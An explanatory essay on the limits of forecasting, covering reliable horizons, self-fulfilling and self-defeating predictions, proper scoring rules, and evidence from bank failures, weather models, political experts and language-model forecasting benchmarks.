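# Forecasting past the reliable horizon and past the forecast's own influence

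## The two limits on a forecast

A forecast is a statement about an event that nobody has yet observed, usually given as a probability. For example, an analyst might put the chance that a certain bank will fail within a year at 20%. Two things limit how useful a forecast can be. First, the forecaster's information helps less the further ahead the date is, until nothing the forecaster knows distinguishes this bank from any other. Second, people act on forecasts, so a probability that was right when the forecaster wrote it down may later become wrong, or may turn out right only because people believed it.

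Statisticians and meteorologists have mostly worked on the first limit. The second has appeared in several fields under different names. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace its history back to John Venn, who observed in 1866 that publishing general remarks about human conduct may influence that conduct, and to the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. Rochberg (1967), working at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, tried to develop a general model of the problem in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* and found almost no earlier attempts. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 as "performative prediction", and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the work since then in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

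### One question along a timeline

Suppose the bank's depositors, owner and supervisor all trust the predictor. Somebody asks whether the bank will fail within a year, and the predictor publishes an answer. Some people act on it, perhaps by moving their deposits or putting in new capital. At the end of the year, the bank has either failed or survived. The time between the forecast and the event is called the forecast horizon, which here is one year.

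The reliable horizon is the point beyond which a forecaster does no better than the base rate, which is how often events of the kind being forecast happen. For failures of American banks, useful information reaches quite far ahead. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses records of most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that failing banks have rising losses on their assets, weakening solvency and a growing dependence on expensive funding from outside their ordinary deposits. Simple ratios from public accounts therefore predict failure well. *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the decline starts many years before the failure. A question about the next year is therefore comfortably within the reliable horizon, but a question about 2056 is presumably beyond it, and the forecaster can only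 fall back on the base rate.

A base rate depends on which cases the forecaster counts. Correia and colleagues found that 15% of all the commercial banks that existed at some time between 1935 and 2023 failed, but that figure covers almost nine decades and is a poor guide to any one year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and takes over failed banks, keeps a list of "problem banks". *Problem banks* (CNNMoney, 2008) reports that 13% of the banks on the list fail on average. In the second quarter of 2026 the list held 47 banks (S&P Global, 2026), out of the 4,238 insured institutions in the FDIC's quarterly figures (FDIC, 2026). If the old average still held, about six of the 47 would fail. A forecaster who knows that a bank is on the list should therefore start from a much higher failure rate than one who knows only that it is insured.

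The other limit is the moment from which the event may depend on the answer. Under Rochberg's test, this is when someone who could plausibly have more than a trivial effect on the event knows of the prediction. A reader who might change one vote in a national election does not count. The test doesn't require evidence that the prediction did affect anything. For the bank, the limit is therefore reached as soon as depositors can read the answer and move their money, which leaves nearly the whole year beyond it.

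For the bank, then, influence begins long before the information runs out. The order can be reversed where people react slowly. Rochberg sketches a model of world food supply in which predictions of famine spur research into farming, and the research produces results only after a fixed number of years. If that delay is ten years and the predictor's knowledge of harvests reaches two years ahead, its information runs out eight years before its warnings could change a harvest. A forecast can also stay short of both limits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites Covid-19 forecasters who kept to horizons so short that changes in public health measures would hardly affect the numbers.

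Better data can extend the reliable horizon, and past it the forecaster can give the base rate or a wide range. But better data about the bank's loans doesn't remove the forecast's effect on deposits. Even a predictor that knew the accounts perfectly would need to know how readers would react to a number before choosing which one to publish, or else it would have to answer a different question.

### How an answer changes the event

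The reaction function, written f, gives the probability f(p) that the event happens once the forecast p is public. Suppose the bank has a 6% chance of failing if the predictor publishes nothing, which is the no-answer baseline. If the predictor publishes p, worried depositors withdraw money and add half of p to the risk, so f(p) = 0.06 + 0.5p. If it publishes its private estimate of 6%, the true chance becomes 9% and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 12%, the chance becomes 0.06 + 0.06, or 12%, and the forecast is right. A forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p, and whether such a forecast exists depends on the shape of f.

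A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, as with the bank, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with a navigation system that names the fastest route out of a concert and sends so many drivers down it that it is no longer the fastest. But Boeken and colleagues call any forecast self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect, which would include the 6% forecast above even though publishing it made failure more likely. It seems clearer to use the two terms for whether publication raises or lowers the event's probability, and to ask separately whether the published number is correct. A weather forecast can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling or self-defeating, because publishing it doesn't change the probability of rain.

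King and Mertens define when a plain prediction, one without probabilities, is self-fulfilling. Someone must treat it as credible and act on it or plan around it, and this must affect a system sensitive to such use, so that the predicted outcome occurs as a result. The prediction need not be published. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a lender makes default more likely when it privately scores a customer as a likely defaulter and raises the interest rate, even if the customer never sees the score. The influence can also enter at the last step of the timeline, when someone records the outcome. Extra police patrols in a predicted crime hotspot may raise the recorded crime rate without changing behaviour there, because the officers notice more of the crime.

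Merton's original definition required the belief to be false at first. King and Mertens drop this requirement, so they can separate two cases. A prophecy is "transformative" if the outcome would not have happened without the prediction, and "operative" if the prediction brought the outcome about but something else would have done so anyway. Bank failures with runs were common before deposit insurance, but Correia and colleagues find them strongly related to weak fundamentals and doubt that runs on sound banks mattered much. If they are right, many bank runs, the textbook example of self-fulfilment, were operative, and a typical bank's reaction function is flatter than the familiar story of a rumour ruining a healthy bank implies. However, none of those banks faced a forecast from a predictor that everybody trusted. Also, a run that brings a failure forward from the third year to the first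 changes the answer to a one-year question, even if the bank was doomed.

### Scoring a forecaster

Someone who pays for forecasts needs a rule for judging them afterwards. One common rule is the Brier score, in its reward form −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 20% the two possible scores are:

Bank fails: −(0.2 − 1)² = −0.64
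Bank survives: −(0.2 − 0)² = −0.04

A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% expects a score of 0.2 × (−0.64) + 0.8 × (−0.04) = −0.16 from reporting 20%. Reporting either 0% or 40% would lower the expected score to −0.20. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports r expects −(r − q)² − q(1 − q). The second term does not contain r, so the best choice is r = q.

A rule with this feature is called proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) say the expected score under such a rule is highest when the forecaster gives the true distribution. A penalty equal to the distance between p and y is not proper. Under it, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.32 by honestly reporting 20% but only 0.20 by reporting zero, and would learn to report every small risk as zero.

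Hendrickson and Buehler generalised a result of the computer scientist John McCarthy. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his 1956 paper imagined a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The first problem, he wrote, was to make the weatherman reveal the probabilities he actually holds. The 1956 paper, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, also states a condition that most later writers leave unsaid, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the client.

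The condition holds for weather but fails for the bank. The derivation above held q fixed while r varied. Once depositors react to the report, q becomes f(r), so the second term also varies with r, and a forecaster paid for accuracy may have a reason to prefer some outcomes to others.

### Four readings of "how likely is Y?"

The question did not specify what the predictor should assume about its own answer or about what people do next. Suppose 100 banks look alike to the predictor. Twenty hold bad loans and 80 are sound, and only the owners know which. A bank with bad loans fails half the time if its owner does nothing and a quarter of the time if the owner adds new capital. Sound banks do not fail. Left to themselves, the owners add capital to 16 of the 20 bad banks and 4 of the sound ones. Let X be adding new capital and Y be failure.

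| Reading of the question | What the predictor works out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is Y if I say nothing? | The no-answer baseline: 4 of the 16 rescued bad banks fail, and 2 of the 4 others | 6% |
| How likely is Y once you have read my answer? | The self-consistent forecast, with depositors reacting as before | 12% |
| How likely is Y if you do X? | Failures if all 100 owners put in capital: a quarter of 20 | 5% |
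| How likely is Y given that you turn out to do X? | Failures among the 20 banks whose owners chose to: 4 of 20 | 20% |

The last two readings assume that the owner gets the answer privately, so that depositors do not react. The third sets the owner's action from outside, whatever the owner knows, which is an intervention, written do(X). The fourth treats the action as evidence, since an owner who puts in capital has probably seen bad loans. If no owner put in capital, 10% of the banks would fail, but only 2.5% of the 80 banks whose owners chose not to add it fail. Capital halves the risk, but the banks that receive it fail eight times as often as the rest. An owner who used the fourth reading to decide whether to add capital would wrongly conclude that it makes banks more likely to fail.

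A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each possible action, such as "5% with new capital, 10% without". Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures for each of several pollution scenarios. Warnings often give only one of these forecasts. Rochberg observes that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" can be shorthand for much weaker claims, including that B will probably happen even if A is done. Without a forecast of how likely B is if A is done, nobody can tell whether A is worth doing.

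Naming an action can also remove the effect of the forecast's own influence. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the event only through that action and no hidden fact influences both the action and the event. The bank would meet neither condition if the predictor published its answer. The hidden fact is the state of the loans, which the owner knows about. Depositors would also react to the forecast, so a forecast conditional on new capital alone would still move the deposits. Kehrenberg and colleagues find a similar difficulty with the lender. Forecasting default separately for each interest rate might account for the effect of the rate, but customers may also rearrange their finances once they know that a model is assessing them.

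People draw conclusions from silence, which complicates the first reading, "if I say nothing". Rochberg imagines a basketball coach whose players expect him to predict a win. If he says nothing before the game, they may conclude that he expects a heavy defeat. Bank supervisors face the same problem. The FDIC withholds the names on its problem list because most of the banks survive and, as CNNMoney explains, naming them would scare off customers. But for some time it published the listed banks' combined assets, and one very large bank joining the list would show up in that total. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* argued that this effectively made the largest banks' bad ratings public already, so regulators should publish the ratings of all banks. The FDIC instead stopped publishing the total. According to American Banker's *Banking finishes 2024 strong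 but less so for small banks*, its acting chairman said the figure could lead people to identify the wrong bank, set off disorderly runs, and make supervisors hesitate to downgrade a bank in trouble.

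## How far ahead forecasts carry information, and what to answer beyond that

A forecast of drought doesn't change the weather, so its only limit is how quickly today's information loses its value. One way to measure that loss is to compare the forecaster with the base rate.

### Skill and the reliable horizon

Take the Brier score as a penalty, (p − y)², so that lower is better, and average it over many questions. The skill score is then:

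Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (base rate's Brier score)

A forecaster who is always certain and always right has a skill of 1. Skill falls to 0 at the reliable horizon, and a forecaster with negative skill should drop the analysis and give the base rate.

Suppose a region is in drought in 20% of years and is in drought now. The chance of drought starts at 100%, which is 80 points above the base rate, and falls back towards 20%. If the excess shrinks by a factor of 0.7 a year, the right forecast for h years from now is:

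P(drought) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^h

This gives 76% after one year, 33% after five and 22% after ten. If the region is not in drought now, the forecast is 6% after one year and rises towards 20% after that.

A forecaster who knows this rule, and always knows whether there is a drought now, has an average skill of 0.7^(2h) when forecasting h years ahead. That is 0.49 at one year, 0.03 at five and 0.0008 at ten. The skill never reaches zero, so in practice the reliable horizon is the point where it becomes too small to measure or to matter. Showing that this forecaster beat the base rate by more than luck would take roughly 700 independent questions at five years and 20,000 at ten.

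The horizon also depends on how well the forecaster uses the information. Someone who expects the present state to continue, and so forecasts either 100% or 0%, has a skill of 2 × 0.7^h − 1. This is 0.40 at one year, reaches zero just before two years, and is −0.66 at five years. This forecaster knows the same facts about the region as the first, but doesn't move the forecast towards the base rate for more distant dates.

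Past the horizon, the right answer is 20%. Giving that number is still useful, because a client who hears nothing may assume the drought will last or put the odds at 50%. Always forecasting 50% gives an average Brier score of 0.25, while always forecasting 20% gives 0.16.

### Weather

The best-known reliable horizon is the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to 1966 work by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People more often credit Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that even tiny errors in the measured starting state grow fast enough to ruin the forecast.

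If errors always doubled every five days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend forecasts by about 17 days. But a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Vonich and Hakim cite, found that such an improvement would extend skill in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days in total. Lorenz's account suggests that this is because the smallest errors grow fastest, so each gain in precision adds less time than the one before. Averaging many slightly different runs of a model cancels some of the random error and keeps some skill up to about 23 days.

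Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. After many rounds, the error at ten days was on average 86% lower than in ordinary forecasts. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather instead of 14. These forecasts of pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere met the usual standard of practical skill for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

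However, nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method requires data on the later weather. The experiment shows that some starting state keeps the model close to the real atmosphere for about a month, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find that state in time to make a forecast. The fit was not trivial, since they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match.

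It is also unclear how much the adjustments corrected errors in the measured weather and how much they made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. In another test they adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. The gap between the two models' average gains narrowed from 64% to 10%. The original improvement therefore seems to come partly from offsetting GraphCast's own faults, and two to three weeks remains the better guide for real forecasts. Beyond that, forecasters should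 give the usual weather for the season.

### Political experts over 25 years

A proper test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, whereas weather forecasters can test a ten-day forecast every day. Most arguments about whether ten-year forecasts work rest on anecdotes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgement mostly covered forecasts one to five years ahead. Its specialists became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and they had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

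A few of the questions in that project ran much longer. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once the last 25-year answers were known. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions turned out "yes".

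| Questions and horizon | Base rate's Brier score | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Experts' skill | Non-experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
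| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The skill columns are calculated from Brier scores rounded to two decimals, so they are rough, and the five-year nuclear row rests on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. Still, the nuclear experts retained considerable skill over 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% probability to the countries that went nuclear within that time and 9% to those that did not. Forecasts about borders had lost most of their skill by then, and expertise made no difference.

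The base rate in this comparison had an unfair advantage, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from outcomes that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. But it was also crude. It was the same for Sweden and Pakistan, so anyone who knew which countries had active weapons programmes could beat it. All the nuclear "yes" answers came from just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. The study is good evidence that forecasting skill can last for 25 years on some questions, but it doesn't show that skill in political forecasting usually lasts that long.

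Some of the error at long range came from arithmetic. The forecasters were estimating the probability that something would happen at least once within a time span, which rises with the length of the span. If the risk is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 10% risk over five years therefore becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. The base rate also has to match the time span in the question. An annual rate of 1% gives a forecast of 1% for a single distant year but 63% for "at some time in the next century".

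### AI forecasters

Most tests of AI forecasters cover events hours or weeks away. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares large language models with betting markets at various times before an event. Both became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market earlier, but market prices adjusted to news faster and were the most accurate close to the event.

*AlphaBet* (2026) reports on a model trained to forecast each event from several earlier dates. Compared with training on one date per event, this improved the Brier score by 0.017 within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 when more than 14 days remained. There was apparently more room to improve at the longer range, but comparing two training methods doesn't show that either beat the base rate. The effect of horizon on scores also varies by model. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the larger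 of two specially trained models scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models with a base rate on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, without giving the models access to news. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, against 0.216 or 0.217 for the base rate, a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. The larger of two Qwen models did no better than the base rate, within the margin of error, and the smaller did worse. Newer Claude versions did not improve on older ones.

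Some of the answers behind these figures may have been in the models' training data. Li and colleagues counted a question as safely in the future if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but they list three of the four Claude models as finishing training after that date. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Opus 4.1, the one model whose training ended earlier, scored best. Li and colleagues also did not split the questions by how long after training they resolved, so their results don't show how skill changes as that gap grows.

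Other work compares AI systems directly with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judges that its benchmark results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and data-rich topics, while the longer-range ones are still open. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. None of these results shows how AI skill relative to the base rate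 changes as the horizon grows from weeks to years, so parity at three weeks is weak evidence about a forecast for 2050.

### Old training data and leaked answers

A language model can also become less accurate over time for reasons unrelated to how far ahead it forecasts. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) generated over 31,000 questions from daily news published between 2020 and 2024. The tested models' average accuracy fell from 65% at the start of the period to 51% at the end on true-or-false questions, and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice questions.

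Part of this decline is a horizon effect. A model without access to news is effectively forecasting from the day its training data ended, so a question about tomorrow, asked a year after that day, is a one-year forecast. Many of the earlier questions also concerned events before that day, which the model could remember. But missing information does not explain the whole decline. Dai and colleagues found that giving the models recent articles helped, but the decline remained. They even gave the models the article containing the answer, which left nothing to forecast. Accuracy then approached 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles than on earlier ones. A model with old training data seems to get worse at reading the news as well as at predicting it. A reliable horizon estimated by plotting accuracy against the time since training will therefore be too short.

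Leaked answers bias the estimate the other way. Researchers often test a model on past questions and let it search only for articles published before a chosen date. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, did this for questions from 2025 and found that later articles still got through, some of which effectively revealed the answer. They removed the ones they found. A longer gap between the forecast and the event leaves more time for someone to publish such an article, so leaks probably inflate the measured accuracy of long-range forecasts the most.

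The mix of questions can also mislead. In Karkar and Chopra's tests without news, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sport, where it did worse than if it had always answered 50%. Each category had only 25 questions. Still, if long-range questions come mainly from the easier subjects, skill will appear to last longer than it does. The cleanest test would ask freshly trained models the same questions in real time, at several dates before the outcome, so that no answer could leak.

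### When to give no number

A forecaster past the reliable horizon usually still has the base rate. Ignorance is a good reason for abstention only when there is no base rate worth giving or no definite question to answer. (The FDIC's reason for withholding names, that publishing them would do harm, has nothing to do with ignorance.)

The 12% base rate for new nuclear powers came from a list of plausible candidates, and counting every country would have given perhaps 2%. The shorter list is easier to defend because Fiji's record has little bearing on Iran. Sometimes, though, a forecaster cannot defend any one base rate. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but a forecast of zero would be absurd, and the record doesn't support any other particular number. The forecaster can then give a wide range and explain what each end assumes, or decline to give a number if the client would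 trust it more than it deserves.

A structural change can make a good base rate obsolete. For example, the record of American bank runs before deposit insurance is a poor guide to runs on insured deposits. Advanced AI could make many base rates unreliable at once. After such a change, the forecaster should ask whether a base rate from a narrower or more recent period still applies, and abstain only if none does.

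When a question is unclear, the forecaster should first find out what it means. Karkar and Chopra asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. One model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly predicted yes with 58% confidence. Given news snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it switched to no. A forecaster who can't ask the client what the question means should give a separate answer for each reading. Open Philanthropy also allows forecasters to answer an imprecise question to convey roughly what they expect, even though nobody may be able to judge the answer later.

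A proper score gives the forecaster no reason to abstain in any of these cases, because it only compares one reported probability with another. The person running the scoring has to decide separately what score abstaining receives. With the reward −(p − y)², an honest forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of −q(1 − q), which is never worse than −0.25. If abstaining scores −1, the same as a confident wrong answer, answering is always better. If abstaining scores 0, it is always at least as good as answering. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so guessing was always the better policy for a model. Some models refused anyway. Mixtral-8x7B, which declined 14% to 28% of the questions when it had no articles, fell to 36% accuracy on true-or-false questions in 2024, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

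If silence instead scores −0.16, the forecaster should answer when q(1 − q) is below 0.16, which means q is below 20% or above 80%. In the drought example, this threshold suppresses the one-year forecast of 76%, even though it is the most informative of the three. A fixed score for silence encourages abstention when the event is uncertain, even if the forecaster knows a great deal about it.

A better rule scores silence relative to the base rate, b. Silence receives the score the base rate would have received on that question, plus a small bonus k. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability q expects to beat the base rate by (q − b)², so answering has a higher expected score than silence only when (q − b)² is greater than k. If k is 0.01, the forecast must differ from the base rate by more than 10 percentage points. Starting from a drought, the forecaster would answer for horizons of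 up to nearly six years and abstain beyond that. If k is zero, silence never has a higher expected score than an honest forecast, and the client can read silence as the base rate.

### Questions that nobody may settle

All of this assumes that somebody eventually settles the question and scores the forecast. If the question is whether a catastrophe will kill everyone by 2100, the forecaster receives a score only if the catastrophe does not happen. Someone who believes the risk is q and reports p therefore expects a score of −(1 − q)p², so reporting zero maximizes the expected score whatever the value of q.

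Less complete catastrophes cause a weaker version of the same problem. If the forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is q, and the chance that anybody settles the question afterwards is s, the best report is qs / (qs + 1 − q). A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, and that the question would have a 50% chance of being settled after a catastrophe, should report about 5%.

Some questions simply take a long time to resolve. In 1997 Tetlock's forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and the last of these questions will not be resolved until 2097. The records needed to settle a question may not last that long. Open Philanthropy notes, for example, that a government agency may stop reliably measuring the variable being forecast.

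Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score, a penalty of −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 0.1% but reports 0.01%. This raises the expected penalty by less than one millionth under the Brier score and by 0.0014 under the logarithmic score, about 1,700 times as much. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason to be careful with small probabilities. It doesn't help if nobody survives to score the forecast, though, and we still observe only one outcome. As Tetlock and colleagues say, nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller.

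One substitute is to score the forecaster now, against another person's report. If the forecaster reports p, the other person reports r, and the reward is −(p − r)², the forecaster does best by reporting the value they expect r to have. This can work if the other person answers honestly, starts from the same assumptions and has all of the forecaster's information and more, because the forecaster's expectation of r is then their own probability. But if everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, everyone does best by saying 5%, whatever they believe.

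The assumptions seem least plausible on the questions where people most need the substitute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Paying a superforecaster according to a specialist's answer would mostly reward guessing what the specialist thinks.

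The other substitute is to score forecasters on related questions that settle soon, and trust the best of them on the distant one. The 25-year study offers some support for this, since accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear proliferation, where the experts had an early lead. But preferring the better forecasters hardly changes the answer to the distant nuclear-war questions. The proliferation experts scored better over 10 and 25 years because they had given lower risks than the others. For 50 years, their average was 29% against the others' 30%, and for 100 years it was 40% against 42%. Their lead was also fragile, since a single nuclear war before 2022 would have reversed it.

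A short-term question may also test the wrong part of a long-term forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will be a nuclear power by 2007. The first thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. A proxy question about survival would have favoured the second forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.64. But North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster had the better estimate of what a surviving North Korea would do. That estimate could be checked after nine years. With human extinction, people could check the answer to the short-term question, but never the estimate of how likely extinction is given that answer.

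## When a published forecast can still be correct

Better information pushes back the reliable horizon, but in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasters also face an obstacle that no amount of information would remove. He reasoned that people act on any economic forecast with enough authority and reach, for instance when firms cut their orders after reading that a slump is coming, and that this necessarily makes the forecast wrong (summarised in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

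The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, a king hears a prophecy that his son will kill him and abandons the child, who grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. The king's reaction helps the prophecy come true, so a prediction can influence an event and still be correct.

The argument that a published forecast could not be correct rested on a regress. A forecaster publishes a number, people react, and the number turns out wrong. The forecaster then publishes a new number that allows for the reaction, but people react to that one too, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) trace this argument to Morgenstern in *Reflexive Prediction*. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied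 that at least one number can still be correct after it is published.

### Simon's election

Simon considered two ways a forecast might move votes. Some voters might switch to the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

Suppose Smith and Jones are the only candidates, and Smith would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Let p be the published forecast of Smith's share and f(p) the share she then receives. (These are vote shares rather than probabilities, but the argument is the same.) Suppose the underdog effect is far stronger than anyone would expect in reality, so that for forecasts between 40% and 60%:

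f(p) = 0.52 − 1.5 × (p − 0.5)

Smith receives 67% of the vote if the published forecast is below 40%, and 37% if it is above 60%. If the forecaster publishes the private estimate of 52%, Smith receives 49% and loses.

Simon's argument shows that some other number must work. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. At the left edge the forecast is 0% and the result can't be lower, so the reaction curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100% and the result can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, nobody can join the two ends with a pencil without touching the diagonal, leaving the square or lifting the pencil.

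```
Result
100% |                                        .
 90% |                                    .
 80% |                                .
 70% |o   o   o   o   o           .
 60% |                  o     .
 50% |                    X
 40% |                .     o o   o   o   o   o
 30% |            .
 20% |        .
 10% |    .
  0% |.
     +-----------------------------------------
      0%                  50%                 100%
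                        Forecast
```

The dots mark the diagonal, the circles show Smith's actual share, and the X marks where they cross. Solving p = 0.52 − 1.5 × (p − 0.5) gives p = 50.8%, so if the forecaster publishes 50.8%, Smith receives that share.

The regress still exists in this example. A forecaster who starts at 52% and keeps correcting would publish 49%, then 53.5%, then 46.75%, and end up alternating between 37% and 67%. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to mean that such corrections eventually catch up with the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. The theorem is about whether a correct number exists, and a forecaster who knows the curve can publish 50.8% at the first attempt.

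### Prices, and what the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani's model describes the market for a typical commodity, where suppliers plan according to the price they expect. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes it as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the price that follows. A correct forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded.

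Suppose the price of wheat will be 120 − 0.5e, where e is the price farmers expect when they plant. If they expect last year's price of 100, the price will be 70. But if a forecaster publishes 70 and the farmers believe it, they plant less and the price is 85. The correct forecast to publish, if farmers will believe it, is 80, because 120 − 0.5 × 80 = 80.

That answer assumes that farmers trust the forecast completely. If their expectation lies halfway between the forecast and last year's price, the correct public forecast is 76, and publishing 80 leads to a price of 75. Palacio-Vera therefore points out that a forecaster needs to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct number even though it exists. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild that followed a farm price over time. The price settled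 down in shrinking swings under perfect public forecasts, provided the market was stable to begin with, but never reached equilibrium under imperfect ones.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". This is true only if private prediction includes working out how people will respond to each number the forecaster might publish, which is often the hardest part. A forecaster can estimate how the weather affects wheat from records of past harvests, but needs a history of published forecasts to estimate how farmers respond to them.

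The economist John Muth built on the 1954 proofs when he developed rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economist's model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes the irony that both Modigliani and Simon came to view rational expectations unfavourably. The claim that a self-consistent forecast exists is much weaker than the assumption that people already hold it.

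### The conditions for one answer, and for only one

When the forecast is a single number, Simon's argument needs only the intermediate value theorem from elementary calculus. The general version uses a theorem that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911, which also covers forecasts of several numbers, such as the shares of three parties. *An essay on the history of DSGE models* (2024), a history of a family of economic models, states the theorem's conditions. The set of possible forecasts must be nonempty, compact (bounded and including its own edges) and convex (containing the straight line between any two of its members), in a finite-dimensional space. If f is continuous and takes every member of the set to a member of the same set, at least one forecast satisfies f(p) = p.

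The conditions on the set of allowed forecasts can matter in practice. Suppose an event always has half the probability that the forecaster announces, so f(p) = p/2. The only self-consistent forecast is zero, so a forecaster who refuses to say 0% has no correct forecast to publish. Rounding also leaves gaps in the set. The election forecaster who may publish only whole percentages can't publish 50.8%, and publishing 51% gives Smith 50.5%.

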